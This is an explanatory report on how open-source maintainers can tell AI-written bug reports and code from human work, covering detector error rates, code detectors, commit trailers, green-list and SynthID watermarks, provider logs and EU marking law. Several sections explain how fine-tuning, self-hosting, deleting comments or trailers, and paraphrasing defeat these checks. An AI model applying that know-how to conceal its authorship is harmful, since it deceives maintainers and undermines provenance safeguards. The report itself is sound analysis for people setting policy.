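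Maintainers of free software might prefer a detector they can run themselves, without sending contributors' messages to a company. Pangram has released an open model, which Visokay and colleagues used for most of their work. They set its threshold so that it flagged 1% of the human texts in a standard test set. On web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of those in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. The errors clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates caused them. A detector's false positive rate can therefore be much higher on the texts someone wants to check than on a benchmark.

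Results are also worse outside English. In a multilingual collection, Pangram 4 caught about 71% of the AI texts and the open model caught 36%. These numbers are only a rough guide to any one language, because the AI texts came from models of around 2023 and the collection didn't include French, Spanish or Japanese.

### Human text that a model has revised

Many people write a draft themselves and ask a model to improve it. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, had four small open-weight models rewrite 1,800 human texts and also write new texts from scratch. With thresholds set to flag 1% of the human originals, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 91% of the new AI texts but only 31% of the rewritten human ones. Binoculars, another detector that scores predictability, flagged 94% and 15%.

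Perrone and Romano did not test any commercial detectors. The general-purpose models that Desai and colleagues tested did better, and the best recognised about 80% of the human texts that an AI had reworded or polished.

Some of the disagreement is about what a detector should flag. In one dataset that Desai and colleagues used, the lightest AI edits changed about 2% of the words, and the researchers still counted the result as AI prose. Pangram's developers don't count such light edits as AI-assisted. A ban on any AI assistance covers these texts, but the detector may label them human and be correct by its developers' definition.

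Translation raises the same difficulty. Masrour and colleagues report that Pangram flagged 0.17% of academic texts that Google Translate had put into English, and count these flags as errors. A project that applies a ban on AI-generated wording literally might instead count the unflagged 99.83% as misses.

A single verdict on a long document can also hide AI-written passages. In 2024, the French journal *L'Esprit d'Archimède* published an article with passages credited to ChatGPT. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports that Pangram 4.1 rated the whole document 93% human, and that some of the credited passages were in sections it confidently labelled human. This is only one document, so it can't be used to estimate an error rate.

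### Writers whose first language is not English

In 2023, Liang and colleagues reported that the detectors of the time were biased against non-native English writers. This is a serious worry for open-source projects, where many contributors write in a second language.

Current commercial detectors appear to be much better. Masrour and colleagues report that Pangram 3.3 flagged none of the 91 essays by non-native writers from the 2023 study. That result alone proves little, because the sample is small and the essays have been public for years, so a developer could have trained on them. Masrour and colleagues warn that public benchmarks become unreliable for this reason.

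University applications provide better evidence. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, examined 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with about five essays. Among people who applied before ChatGPT's release, GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8%, and Pangram from 0.3%. Isley and colleagues found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants, or those who had taken an English test, more often than others.

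These applicants probably write better English than many people who report software bugs, and they all had time to polish their essays. Garland's objection still applies, because a low average error rate can hide a few people who naturally write like a model and would tend to be wrongly flagged repeatedly.

Isley and colleagues also show how much formatting can matter. Before running the detectors, they removed leftover headings, essay questions and formatting marks. This changed the verdict on 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to not AI.

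### Human judges

In a 2025 experiment, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer found that people who often write with ChatGPT can accurately judge, without software, whether a text is AI-generated. According to Akinode's *Third-Party Pangram Evaluations* (2025), the researchers first asked people with different amounts of experience with language models to judge a set of texts. One participant was almost always right, so the researchers recruited four more people with a similar background. The full collection had 300 articles.

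Professional reading experience doesn't seem to be enough to identify AI-generated text reliably. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, half of them AI-generated according to GPTZero. The officers' AUROC was only 0.70. When they leaned towards judging an essay AI-generated, GPTZero's label matched 68% of the time. They also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for quality.

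A maintainer who uses language models every day may be closer to the first group, but few maintainers have tested themselves on texts of known origin. Someone who rejects suspicious messages and never learns whether AI wrote them can stay confident while often being wrong.

### How often a flag is right

Error rates alone don't tell a maintainer how likely it is that a flagged text came from an AI. That also depends on how common AI text is among the submissions. If $\pi$ is the share of submissions that are AI-generated, $s$ the share of those that the detector catches and $f$ the false positive rate, then the probability that a flag is right is

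$$P(\text{AI}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose a project receives 10,000 submissions, of which 500 are AI-generated. A detector catches 99% of AI text and wrongly flags 0.5% of human text. It will flag 495 AI submissions and about 48 human ones, so about 91% of its flags will be right.

Now suppose the project bans AI-generated work, and most people comply. Only 100 AI submissions remain, and most of them are disguised, so the detector catches 30. It also flags about 50 human submissions. Only 38% of its flags are right, although it wrongly flags human writing at the same rate as before.

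The false positive rate has a very large effect here. The table repeats both cases with a rate of 0.01%, roughly what Visokay and colleagues measured for Pangram 4 on old web pages.

| AI submissions among 10,000 | Share caught | False positive rate | AI submissions flagged | Human submissions flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99% | 0.5% | 495 | 48 | 91% |
| 100 | 30% | 0.5% | 30 | 50 | 38% |
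| 500 | 99% | 0.01% | 495 | 1 | 99.8% |
| 100 | 30% | 0.01% | 30 | 1 | 97% |

If the best detectors are as accurate on bug reports as on web pages, their flags are strong evidence even when AI text is rare. That is a big assumption, given how much worse Pangram's open model did on real pages than on benchmark texts. For 95% of flags to be right in the case with 100 AI submissions, the false positive rate must be below about 0.016%. To be reasonably sure of a rate that low, a project would need to run the detector on nearly 19,000 messages known to be human-written and get no false positives.

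A ban also doesn't always make AI text rare. The master's programme that Isley and colleagues studied explicitly prohibited generative AI, but GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants in 2025. If it wrongly flagged about 0.8% of applicants, as in earlier years, then almost 99% of the flagged applicants had submitted an AI-generated essay. A detector whose flags are nearly always right in a programme like this can therefore often be wrong where AI text is rare.

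Repeated checking makes it more likely that an honest contributor will be falsely flagged. Someone who writes 100 messages, each with a 0.5% chance of a false flag, has a 39% chance of at least one if the errors are independent. If the false-flag rate is 0.01% per message, the chance falls to 1%.

A second detector can help if it works differently from the first. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram's open model and Binoculars on 1.77 million old English-language pages, and the number of pages that both wrongly flagged was almost exactly what chance would predict. Suppose two detectors with independent errors each wrongly flag 0.5% of human text and catch 30% of the 100 disguised submissions. Both would flag about nine of the AI submissions and, on average, 0.25 human ones, so 97% of the double flags would be right, but requiring both flags would miss about 91 AI submissions.

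### What a flag can justify

A flag is enough reason to ask a question, even if only 38% of flags are correct. A maintainer can ask whether the contributor used a model, why they chose a particular approach, or how they reproduced the bug. Answering takes an honest contributor a few minutes, and the answers are useful whoever wrote the text. The question should be neutral because, in the worst case above, most of the people asked have done nothing wrong.

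A flag can also justify a closer look. The maintainer could remove templates and formatting and run the detector again, try a different kind of detector, or read the contributor's earlier messages. If a report describes a function that doesn't exist, that error is a much better reason to reject it than a detector's score, and the maintainer doesn't need to determine who wrote it.

Penalties need more than one flag in most projects. Some maintainers may accept an occasional mistake when declining a single change, but banning someone or accusing them in public is much more serious. In May 2026, critics accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. The writer was later cleared of misconduct, according to Desai and colleagues, but only after a very public dispute. CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) reports that the newsletter platform Substack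 is letting readers scan posts with Pangram, which one critic summed up as "guilty until proven human". Public accusations may become more common now that ordinary readers can run the checks.

Before imposing a serious penalty, a project should have evidence other than the text's style, such as an admission, a chatbot's reply accidentally left in the message, or a contributor's inability to explain their own work. Several flags on long texts from the same person are also evidence, but weaker than they appear if that person's natural style resembles a model's.

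Even a correct flag usually doesn't show which model the contributor used. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For the other eight developers, the best result was 35%. Models usually attributed text from Kimi K3, an open-weight model, to Claude, and text from Alibaba's Qwen models to GPT. If a project allowed ethically sourced models and banned the rest, a flag would rarely show whether a contributor had broken the rule.

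## Telling AI-written code from human-written code

Most contributions to a software project are code, and detectors built for prose do badly on it. *An Empirical Study on Automatically Detecting AI-Generated Source Code* (Suh, Tafreshipour and colleagues, 2024) tested five of them, including the then-current version of GPTZero, on Python, Java and C++ code. The AI samples came from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Gemini Pro and StarCoder2. Each detector's average accuracy was between 48% and 51%, no better than guessing. In the tests with code from Gemini Pro, GPTZero labelled every sample human.

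Suh and colleagues suggest that these detectors had learned only from prose. Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, point to the regular syntax of code. This probably matters more, because it leaves few choices that could reveal whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

### How few choices a short function leaves

Suppose a file already contains a function `parse_host(value)`, which raises `ValueError("invalid host")` when it receives a bad host name. Someone asks for the same check on port numbers, and a contributor adds this:

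```python
def parse_port(value):
    port = int(value)
    if not 0 < port < 65536:
        raise ValueError("invalid port")
    return port
```

The function has 27 tokens if we count each name, number, string and symbol as one. Factors outside the author's control determine almost all of them.

| Line | What settles the tokens | What the author still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| `def parse_port(value):` | Python requires `def`, the parentheses and the colon. Both names copy the neighbouring function. | Almost nothing |
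| `port = int(value)` | The text has to become a number, and `int` is the usual way to do that. `value` must match the line above. | The name `port` |
| `if not 0 < port < 65536:` | Valid port numbers run from 1 to 65535. `port` must match the line above. | How to write the check, for example `port < 1 or port > 65535` |
| `raise ValueError("invalid port")` | The neighbouring function uses the same error and wording. | Almost nothing |
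| `return port` | The caller needs the number. | Almost nothing |

The author's third real choice is whether to add a comment. Many projects run a formatter, a program that rewrites spacing and line breaks in a fixed style, so layout doesn't help distinguish AI-written code from human-written code either. Tokens this predictable add almost nothing to a score like Fast-DetectGPT's. Having so few choices also makes code hard to watermark.

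Three choices are weak evidence of AI authorship, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that people split evenly between two options for each choice, that a model takes its favourite option 80% of the time, and that the choices are independent. The model makes all three favourite choices in 51% of its patches, and people make the same three in 12.5% of theirs. This pattern is the strongest evidence of AI that the three choices can provide, but it is only about four times as common in AI patches as in human ones. A detector that relies on these choices and must wrongly flag no more than 1% of human patches can therefore catch at most about 4% of AI patches. As with prose, longer samples allow more reliable judgments.

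*From Tokens to Files* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the evidence lies in the code itself. With the false positive rate set at 1%, one version of the researchers' detector caught 47.1% of files that contained AI code. This fell to 21.4% when they left out the comments, and to 6.4% when they scored only the code tokens. Comments are prose, which gives whoever writes them far more freedom than code does. The code tokens still gave an AUROC of 0.744, so they carry some information, but rarely enough to classify a single file confidently.

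Suh and colleagues found a much smaller effect. Their best detector lost less than four points out of 100 when they removed comments. The two results are compatible because Suh and colleagues did not hold the false positive rate down to 1%, and the loss is large only when false positives must be kept rare. Leaving out comments also had a small effect on the AUROC in the test by Xu and colleagues, lowering it from 0.837 to 0.802.

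### Familiar and unfamiliar code

Detectors trained on code do much better than the prose detectors, at least on the kind of code they learned from. In *Droid*, Orel, Paul and colleagues (2025) collected over a million samples in seven programming languages, with AI code from 43 models, and trained a detector called DroidDetect. In SemEval-2026 Task 13, a research competition that builds on that collection, teams including Chauhan and Nur trained detectors on solutions to programming puzzles in Python, C++ and Java. The organisers then tested the detectors on five more languages and on research and production code. In *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with two million samples, nine languages and 77 models.

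These studies report F1, which combines the share of a detector's flags that are correct with the share of AI code it catches. They average F1 over the human and AI classes, so guessing scores about 0.5.

| Study | Trained on | Then tested on | F1 on familiar code | F1 on unfamiliar code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | One dataset | A different dataset, often in another language | 0.83 | 0.43 |
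| Orel and colleagues, *Droid* | Programming puzzles | General-purpose software | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Orel and colleagues, *AICD Bench* | Puzzles in three languages | Other kinds of code in the same languages | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Chauhan and Nur | Puzzles, 91% of them in Python | A mixture including new languages and new kinds of code | 0.99 | 0.85 |

The *AICD Bench* scores are averages over many detectors, some of them very simple. Testing on a new language lowered the average only to 0.42, while testing on a new kind of code lowered it further. Puzzle solutions are short and have few comments, while research code often has long ones, so a detector can easily mistake a difference in purpose for a difference in authorship.

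Chauhan and Nur's result is the most encouraging, but their detector recognised only 76% of human code as human, so a maintainer who relied on it would wrongly suspect about one human submission in four. *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken, 2026) reports a score of 0.789 in the same competition.

Xu and colleagues tested a detector on the Droid collection before and after training it on Droid's own examples. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 14.5% of the AI code before the training and 94% after. They conclude that most of the difference between human and AI code in such collections comes from how researchers built each collection. If so, a score of 0.99 on such a collection is a poor guide to how well a detector would work on a real project.

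Their own test used more recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. For some files, one model described a human-written file and another wrote a new file from the description alone. Other files mixed human and AI code. The best version of the detector caught 48.4% of all these files at a 1% false positive rate. Its AUROC was about 0.95 when AI had written the whole file, 0.79 when AI had completed a file that a person began, and 0.64 when AI had filled gaps inside one. When the AI passages were typically four lines or shorter, the detector performed close to chance. A model that works inside a human file, as happens with many small patches, picks up that file's names and layout.

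The false positive rate stayed low on real code. Xu and colleagues ran the detector on 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022, and it flagged between 0.55% and 0.81% of them, depending on the version, but the rate was about ten times higher in the worst-affected programming language. When the detector marked individual lines, it wrongly marked 17% of them, so a highlighted line isn't proof that AI wrote it.

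Detection also depends on which model wrote the code. In *AICD Bench*, the detector that was best at identifying which model family wrote a sample labelled 48% of code from StarCoder, an open-weight family, as human-written, compared with fewer than 1% of samples from OpenAI's models. Orel and colleagues note that StarCoder was trained mainly on open-source code written by people, and that the family includes base models, which have had no further training to follow instructions. Suh and colleagues tested a StarCoder2 model that had this further training and found its code among the easiest to detect. The further training may therefore give much AI code its recognisable style. If so, code from a base model run on someone's own machine would be especially hard to detect.

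### Estimating a share and judging one patch

A detector that makes many errors can still measure how common AI code is. In *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a classifier on Python functions and applied it to millions of changes on GitHub. Their human examples came mostly from 2018, before capable coding models existed, and their AI examples came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini. The classifier's AUROC was 0.964. The version published in *Science* (2026) covers more than 30 million changes by 160,097 developers and estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States. The data in the earlier version end in December 2024, so the share is probably much higher now.

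The researchers did not simply count flags. If $d$ is the share of functions that the detector flags, $s$ the share of AI functions it catches and $f$ its false positive rate, then the estimated share of AI functions is

$$\hat y=\frac{d-f}{s-f}$$

Suppose that AI wrote 3,000 of 10,000 functions, and a detector catches 90% of AI functions and wrongly flags 8% of human ones. It flags 2,700 AI functions and 560 human ones, or 32.6% of the total. The formula gives (0.326 − 0.08) / (0.9 − 0.08) = 0.30, which is the true share of AI functions, even though the detector mislabelled 860 functions.

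The correction works because it depends only on the number of errors, which is predictable in a large sample. It can't identify which of the flagged functions are the 560 written by humans. Applied to a single function, the formula gives an AI "share" of 112% if the function is flagged ($d = 1$) and −10% if it isn't. In this example, a maintainer can conclude only that a flag has an 83% chance of being right, and that uncertainty doesn't average out when there is only one patch to decide on.

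Detection improves with more of one person's code, as it does with prose. Daniotti and colleagues estimated each developer's AI use from eight functions at a time and found that larger groups of functions reduced the measurement error.

The aggregate can also be wrong if the error rates differ between the test data and the real code. If the detector in the example actually flagged 12% of human functions on GitHub, the estimate would be 33% instead of 30%. Researchers can partly check for this by running a detector on code written before AI tools existed, but it is harder to check how many functions from newer models the detector misses.

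### Evidence outside the code

Because it is hard to tell from the code alone whether AI wrote it, maintainers often look at how contributors submitted it. The clearest evidence is a trace left by the tool. Developers submit changes as commits, each with a short message, and tools such as Claude Code can add a line called a trailer to that message, naming the tool as co-author.

Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for trailers, accounts belonging to tools, and settings files. In data up to October 2025, they found 850,157 commits involving Claude Code. Searching only for the tool's own account would have found 3.3% of them. Other tools leave almost no trace in commits. In data from December 2024, 28,909 projects contained a settings file for Cursor, an AI code editor, but the researchers could attribute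 no commits to it.

A trailer is therefore good evidence that a tool was involved, but it doesn't show how much of the code the tool wrote. A missing trailer is very weak evidence that a person worked alone, because contributors can delete trailers, and pasting in code from a self-hosted model doesn't create one.

Another sign is the use of a function or option that doesn't exist. Models sometimes invent these, but people also misremember names. An agent that runs its code before submitting it will usually find the mistake, so this sign mostly helps detect careless use of AI.

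Volume and speed can also arouse suspicion, for example when a newcomer submits several long changes to unrelated parts of a project in one afternoon, or answers a detailed review with a complete rewrite minutes later. But someone could have worked on the changes for months before submitting any of them. Either way, a maintainer can limit the number or size of submissions without deciding whether AI wrote them.

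As with a flagged text, maintainers can ask the contributor to explain the change. Hora and Robbes found that 88 of the 118 policies they studied require a person to oversee AI-assisted work. Ghostty's maintainers tell people not to contribute if they can't explain their changes without AI tools. These questions work best in a live conversation, because a contributor answering in writing could ask the model for the explanation. Even then, they test whether the contributor understands the code, not who wrote it. Someone who studied AI-written code carefully would pass, and an honest contributor who is nervous or has weak English might not.

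Asking contributors to explain their code suits a rule that requires understanding better than it suits a ban. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, chose such a rule for its own software. It considers a blanket ban impractical to enforce, so it requires contributors to understand their code and to write comments and documentation themselves. Xu and colleagues found much of the evidence of AI use in comments, but a detector that scored only comments caught just 23% of the AI files.

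### When good habits look suspicious

Projects have long asked contributors for consistent formatting, clear comments and thorough tests. Models can now produce all of these in seconds, so a maintainer who judges code by its style may start to distrust the contributors who follow the project's guidelines most closely. This is a serious objection to relying on style, and the errors of trained detectors support it.

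Chauhan and Nur's detector flagged a human-written function as AI, apparently because it was concise and had no comments. The function's body was a single line, `return sorted(arr)[:n//2]`. The detector also classified a GPT-4 function as human, apparently because its comments resembled those in a programming tutorial. A maintainer who believes that heavy commenting is a sign of AI would have made the opposite guess in both cases. In *AICD Bench*, every detector wrongly flagged some of the same human samples. When Orel and colleagues read those samples, they found no consistent signs of AI, such as wordy comments or unusual names, and concluded that the code differed from the human examples used in training.

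The objection applies much less to a trailer or a contributor's failure to explain a change, since neither depends on how tidy the code is. Detectors do find some information in style, but people can change their style once they know what arouses suspicion. Leaving out comments more than halved the share of AI files that Xu and colleagues caught, and a contributor could probably get a similar effect by deleting them before submitting. An honest contributor who feared a false accusation might also delete comments, and in both cases the project would get code that is harder to maintain.

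## Watermarks and usage records, and how self-hosting removes them

A company that runs a language model can make the model's output easier to recognise by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern that readers don't notice but that someone with a secret key can test for. Ordinary detectors look for habits of style, which differ between models and which some people share. The company chooses the watermark's pattern, so it can calculate how often human text would match it by chance.

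### The green-list watermark

Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) proposed the best-known method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, and later methods such as the one in *BiMark* (2025) build on it. Before a model picks a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A token's probability is proportional to $e$ raised to the power of its logit. The watermark changes the last step, in which the program picks a token:

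1. The program feeds the secret key and the preceding token into a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which contains a share $\gamma$ of all tokens, and a red list, which contains the rest.
3. The program adds a fixed number $\delta$ to the logit of every green token and then picks a token in the usual way.
4. It repeats these steps for the next token, with a new pair of lists.

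A $\delta$ of 2 multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by $e^2$, or about 7.4. When two synonyms would otherwise be equally likely and only one is green, the model picks the green one 88% of the time. When a red token would otherwise have a 99.9% probability, the model still picks it at least 99.3% of the time.

*Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) also describes a stricter version, in which the program never picks a red token. This would ruin code because, for example, Python requires a colon at the end of a function's first line, and with lists of equal size the colon would be red about half the time. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) describes another variant, in which the green list never changes and is itself the secret key. Replacing a word then affects only that word's colour, while in the original method it also changes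 the lists for the next token.

To test a text, someone with the key rebuilds the lists at each position and counts the green tokens. In unmarked text the count behaves like the number of heads in a series of coin flips, or, as *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) puts it more exactly, it follows a binomial distribution. If the text has $T$ tokens and $G$ of them are green, the test statistic is

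$$z=\frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would give, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that number.

If $\gamma$ is 0.5, an unmarked message of 200 tokens would contain about 100 green ones by chance, with a standard deviation of 7.07. A message with 130 green tokens therefore has a $z$ of 30/7.07, or about 4.2, and only about one unmarked message in 70,000 would contain at least that many. A short piece of unmarked code with 40 tokens would contain about 20 green ones, with a standard deviation of 3.16. If a snippet of that length has 22, $z$ is only about 0.6, and roughly a third of unmarked snippets would score at least as high.

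The code is harder to test partly because it is short. Even if 65% of its tokens were green, as in the message, $z$ would be only 1.9. Code also leaves the model fewer free choices, which lowers the share of green tokens. Reaching a $z$ of 4 takes about 180 tokens at 65% green, but 1,600 at 55%. The port-checking function in the previous section had 27 tokens and about three real choices. If all three came out green and the other 24 tokens split evenly, $z$ would be 0.58.

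When a text is long enough, this test has a big advantage over a detector. The key assigns tokens to the lists at random, so people who naturally write like a model, or who write in a second language, are no more likely to match than anyone else. The calculation assumes that the tokens are independent, which can be false if a text repeats one phrase many times. A person who quotes a long passage of marked AI text will also match.

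### SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in 2024, also relies on a key and the preceding tokens, but it has no fixed boost. It draws several candidate tokens using the model's own probabilities, so a likely token can appear more than once. It then uses the key and the last few tokens to give each candidate a random-looking score for each round of a tournament. The higher-scoring candidate in each pair advances, and the winner of the last round becomes the next token. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) ran the reference version, in which the tournament had nine keys and the scores depended on the previous four tokens.

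Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) uses the example of a sentence that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". If the two words are equally likely and the tournament has one round, the two candidates are the same word half the time, and the round changes nothing. The other half of the time, the word with the higher score wins. If that word is "grey", its probability rises from 50% to 75%. After different preceding words, the key might give "overcast" the higher score, so over many sentences each word appears about as often as it would without the watermark. A green-list boost, by contrast, can make unlikely words more common even on average.

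If the model gives one token a probability of 99%, the two candidates differ only about 2% of the time, and a single round can shift that probability by at most one percentage point. This is why Anthropic warns that the mark is sparse in factual passages and very sparse in code, though it can still appear in comments. SynthID-Text also leaves a token unmarked when the few tokens just before it repeat a sequence from earlier in the output. Code repeats short sequences more than prose does, so this rule probably weakens the mark in code further.

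Anthropic reports that Google DeepMind served the watermarked model to some Gemini users and found no significant difference in their ratings. The watermark therefore seems to affect users very little.

Google uses SynthID to watermark text in the Gemini app and on the web, according to Search Engine Journal. The publication also reported in summer 2026 that OpenAI's list of marked formats included images and audio but not text. Anthropic started watermarking text later than Google but now does so for most of its models. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 Claude models with a text watermark, which also applies in Claude Code. On six of the older models, the watermark may be missing if the user changes the sampling settings.

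A watermark match shows only that Claude probably processed the text at some point. Text in which Claude fixed only grammar and punctuation would probably have no detectable mark, but a translation by Claude carries the mark because Claude chose every word. Projects that forbid AI-generated wording but allow translation would therefore still have to ask what the contributor did.

Most maintainers can't run the test. Anthropic offers its text detector to organisations such as regulators, news media, researchers and European civil society groups, and to some businesses. A software foundation might qualify, but a volunteer checking a suspicious bug report probably wouldn't. Google released a SynthID detector publicly in October 2026, but *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) describes it as a tool for images and videos.

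Without the key, it is hard to tell whether a model has a watermark at all. Desyatirikov applied a published test to Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is marked. The test prompts a model to copy out a number and then choose one of four words, and checks whether the choice depends on the number in the way a watermark would cause. It found no such effect in any of ten initial configurations. A redesigned test found a large effect on Fable and almost none on two Claude models that were unmarked at the time. But Fable had refused 44% of the requests, more often for some numbers than for others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules set in advance. An unmarked open-weight model later showed an effect of the same size. Since thousands of responses left this much doubt, a maintainer without the key could not expect to find the mark in one message.

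### What a hosted service can check

A company's logs may link an output to an account and a time, whereas a watermark carries no information about the user. The company can also search its logs for a disputed text, even if the text is code that must be written too exactly to contain a watermark.

Krishna and colleagues (2023), who built the paraphrasing model DIPPER, tested this kind of search in *Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text, but Retrieval Is an Effective Defense*. They stored 15 million outputs from one model and looked for the one closest in meaning to each disputed text. The search caught between 80% and 97% of paraphrased AI texts while wrongly matching 1% of human-written ones. Rewording is much less effective against this search than against a detector that depends on exact wording. However, only the company that produced the output can run the search, and only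 while it keeps the records. A match also proves little when the text is short and commonplace.

Courts can require companies to keep and disclose these records. In May 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted, as evidence in copyright suits by The New York Times and others. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations. A publisher in a dispute over one manuscript could ask a court for far fewer records. A maintainer is unlikely to go to court over a bug report, and a company has good privacy reasons to refuse a maintainer who asks without a court order.

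The contributor can also use the records. Someone accused of having a model write a patch could show the maintainer a conversation in which the model only explained a protocol. This helps honest people who admit to some use, but it can't clear someone who says they used no AI, since they might have a second account or have used another company's service.

### Running the model at home

A contributor who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home takes over everything the company did. The downloaded parameters contain neither of the watermarks described above. Both are applied by the program that picks tokens from the model's probabilities, and the contributor now chooses that program. Google DeepMind's method is available in open-source software, so a contributor could switch it on, but a maintainer would still need the contributor's key to test for it.

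Self-hosting also leaves no central log to search. A court could order the contributor to hand over the computer, but the program may never have saved the conversation. If it did save one, the contributor could have edited the file, and no outside company holds a copy to compare it with.

Watermarks and usage records depend on where the model runs. Many companies host open-weight models for paying customers. When a contributor uses one of these services, the company processes the prompts and outputs and may keep them. Choosing an open-weight model for its ethically sourced training data therefore doesn't by itself remove the usage records.

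Most maintainers never had access to the watermark keys or usage logs, so a maintainer who receives a bug report has almost the same evidence wherever the model ran. Self-hosting makes the biggest difference for people who could have obtained the company's evidence, such as a publisher in a lawsuit, a regulator or a researcher with access to a watermark detector.

### Watermarks built into the weights

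Researchers have tried to put the watermark into the model's parameters, so that it would appear whatever program the user runs the model with. Some train the model to imitate a watermarked model's output until it favours the green tokens without any boost. Others change the parameters slightly according to a secret key.

These marks survive some common changes. Many people shrink a model to fit on a home computer by quantisation, which stores each parameter less precisely, or by pruning, which removes parameters that contribute little. *OpenMarkX* (2025) finds that existing marks remain reliable after both. The marks fade noticeably when someone merges the model with another or fine-tunes it (trains it further on new examples).

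The researchers fine-tuned marked copies of Meta's Llama 3 8B on mathematics problems and measured how much of the output a tester could still recognise.

| Fine-tuning steps | Human text wrongly matched | Caught with the new method | Caught with the best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5% | 70% | 48% |
| 300 | 1% | 43% | 22% |
| 1,500 | 5% | 37% | 23% |
| 1,500 | 1% | 17% | 8% |

The new method lasts longer, but after 1,500 steps a tester who accepts 1% false matches would still miss 83% of the output. *OpenStamp* (2026) reports the same general pattern after training watermarked copies of an older Llama model on up to about 60 million tokens of web text. Every watermark it tested weakened, including its own, which held up best.

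Whether a watermark appears to survive fine-tuning also depends on the text tested. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) argues that someone who fine-tunes a model for a task will mostly use it for that task, so researchers should look for the watermark there. In its tests, none of the watermarks survived fine-tuning on mathematics when checked in 200-token answers to mathematics questions. *OpenStamp* adds that after training on instructions, a watermark can stay strong in general text but weaken in the model's answers to instructions, and most people use models for such answers.

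Fine-tuning an open-weight model is ordinary practice. A contributor might train one on a project's code so that it follows the project's conventions, and weaken its watermark without knowing it had one. A missing watermark is therefore not a sign of bad faith. The experiments used fairly small models and published watermarks, and a better watermarking method may appear, but people will still be able to use the unmarked models they have already downloaded.

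### Fine-tuning also changes the style

Fine-tuning can also remove the evidence used by detectors that look for a model's usual style. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) demonstrate this most clearly in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*. They asked writers with graduate training in creative writing, as well as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to imitate the styles of 50 award-winning authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. They then had 159 expert and lay readers compare the excerpts in pairs without knowing who or what had written them.

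At first the models worked only from prompts, and the experts strongly preferred the human writers. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of individual authors, and the experts' preference reversed for both closeness to the author's style and writing quality. Detection software flagged 97% of the excerpts produced by prompting and 3% of those from the fine-tuned models. The median cost of training a model and producing the text was \$81 per author.

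Chakrabarty and colleagues say readers' preference changed because fine-tuning removed stylistic quirks such as a high density of clichés. This fits the evidence from code, where a model without the usual further training was harder to recognise. The result is strong evidence for literary prose but weaker evidence for bug reports, because few people have a career's worth of one person's writing to train on. Detectors have also improved since 2025, so the 3% figure may be out of date.

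OpenAI trained and hosted the fine-tuned model in this study, so it could keep records of the training data and the model's output. Someone who fine-tuned and ran an open-weight model at home would leave no such records, though the study doesn't establish that a model small enough to run at home would imitate an author as well.

### What EU law requires of providers

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect it as AI-generated. A provider is a person or organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and offers it or puts it into use under their own name. The marking must be effective, robust, reliable and compatible with other systems, as far as technically feasible.

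The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, an amendment adopted that year, gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), so the duty now covers both old and new systems. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

Companies can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Its signatories agree to watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, though a watermark may be less reliable at that length than in very long text. They normally also add signed information to images and to documents such as PDFs, but plain text has nowhere to put it. They must offer a way to check for their marks, though for plain text they may limit access to verified experts. They have until 2 February 2027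 to make their detectors work together, which should help people who have access but don't know which company's model to test for.

Keeping logs is optional under the code, and logs alone are not enough to comply. A signatory that keeps them must record only outputs and let users control what it stores and for how long. The code therefore doesn't guarantee that a company will have a record to search.

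The biggest gap for software projects is that the marking duty does not cover source code, as the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains. A company may mark the comments in a patch anyway, but the law gives maintainers no right to expect a mark in the code.

The European Commission (2026) explains in its guidelines that an open-source licence doesn't exempt a complete AI system from Article 50, so a company that offers a chat program built on an open-weight model has to mark the program's output. A developer who publishes only the model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to mark output. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle how Article 50 is interpreted.

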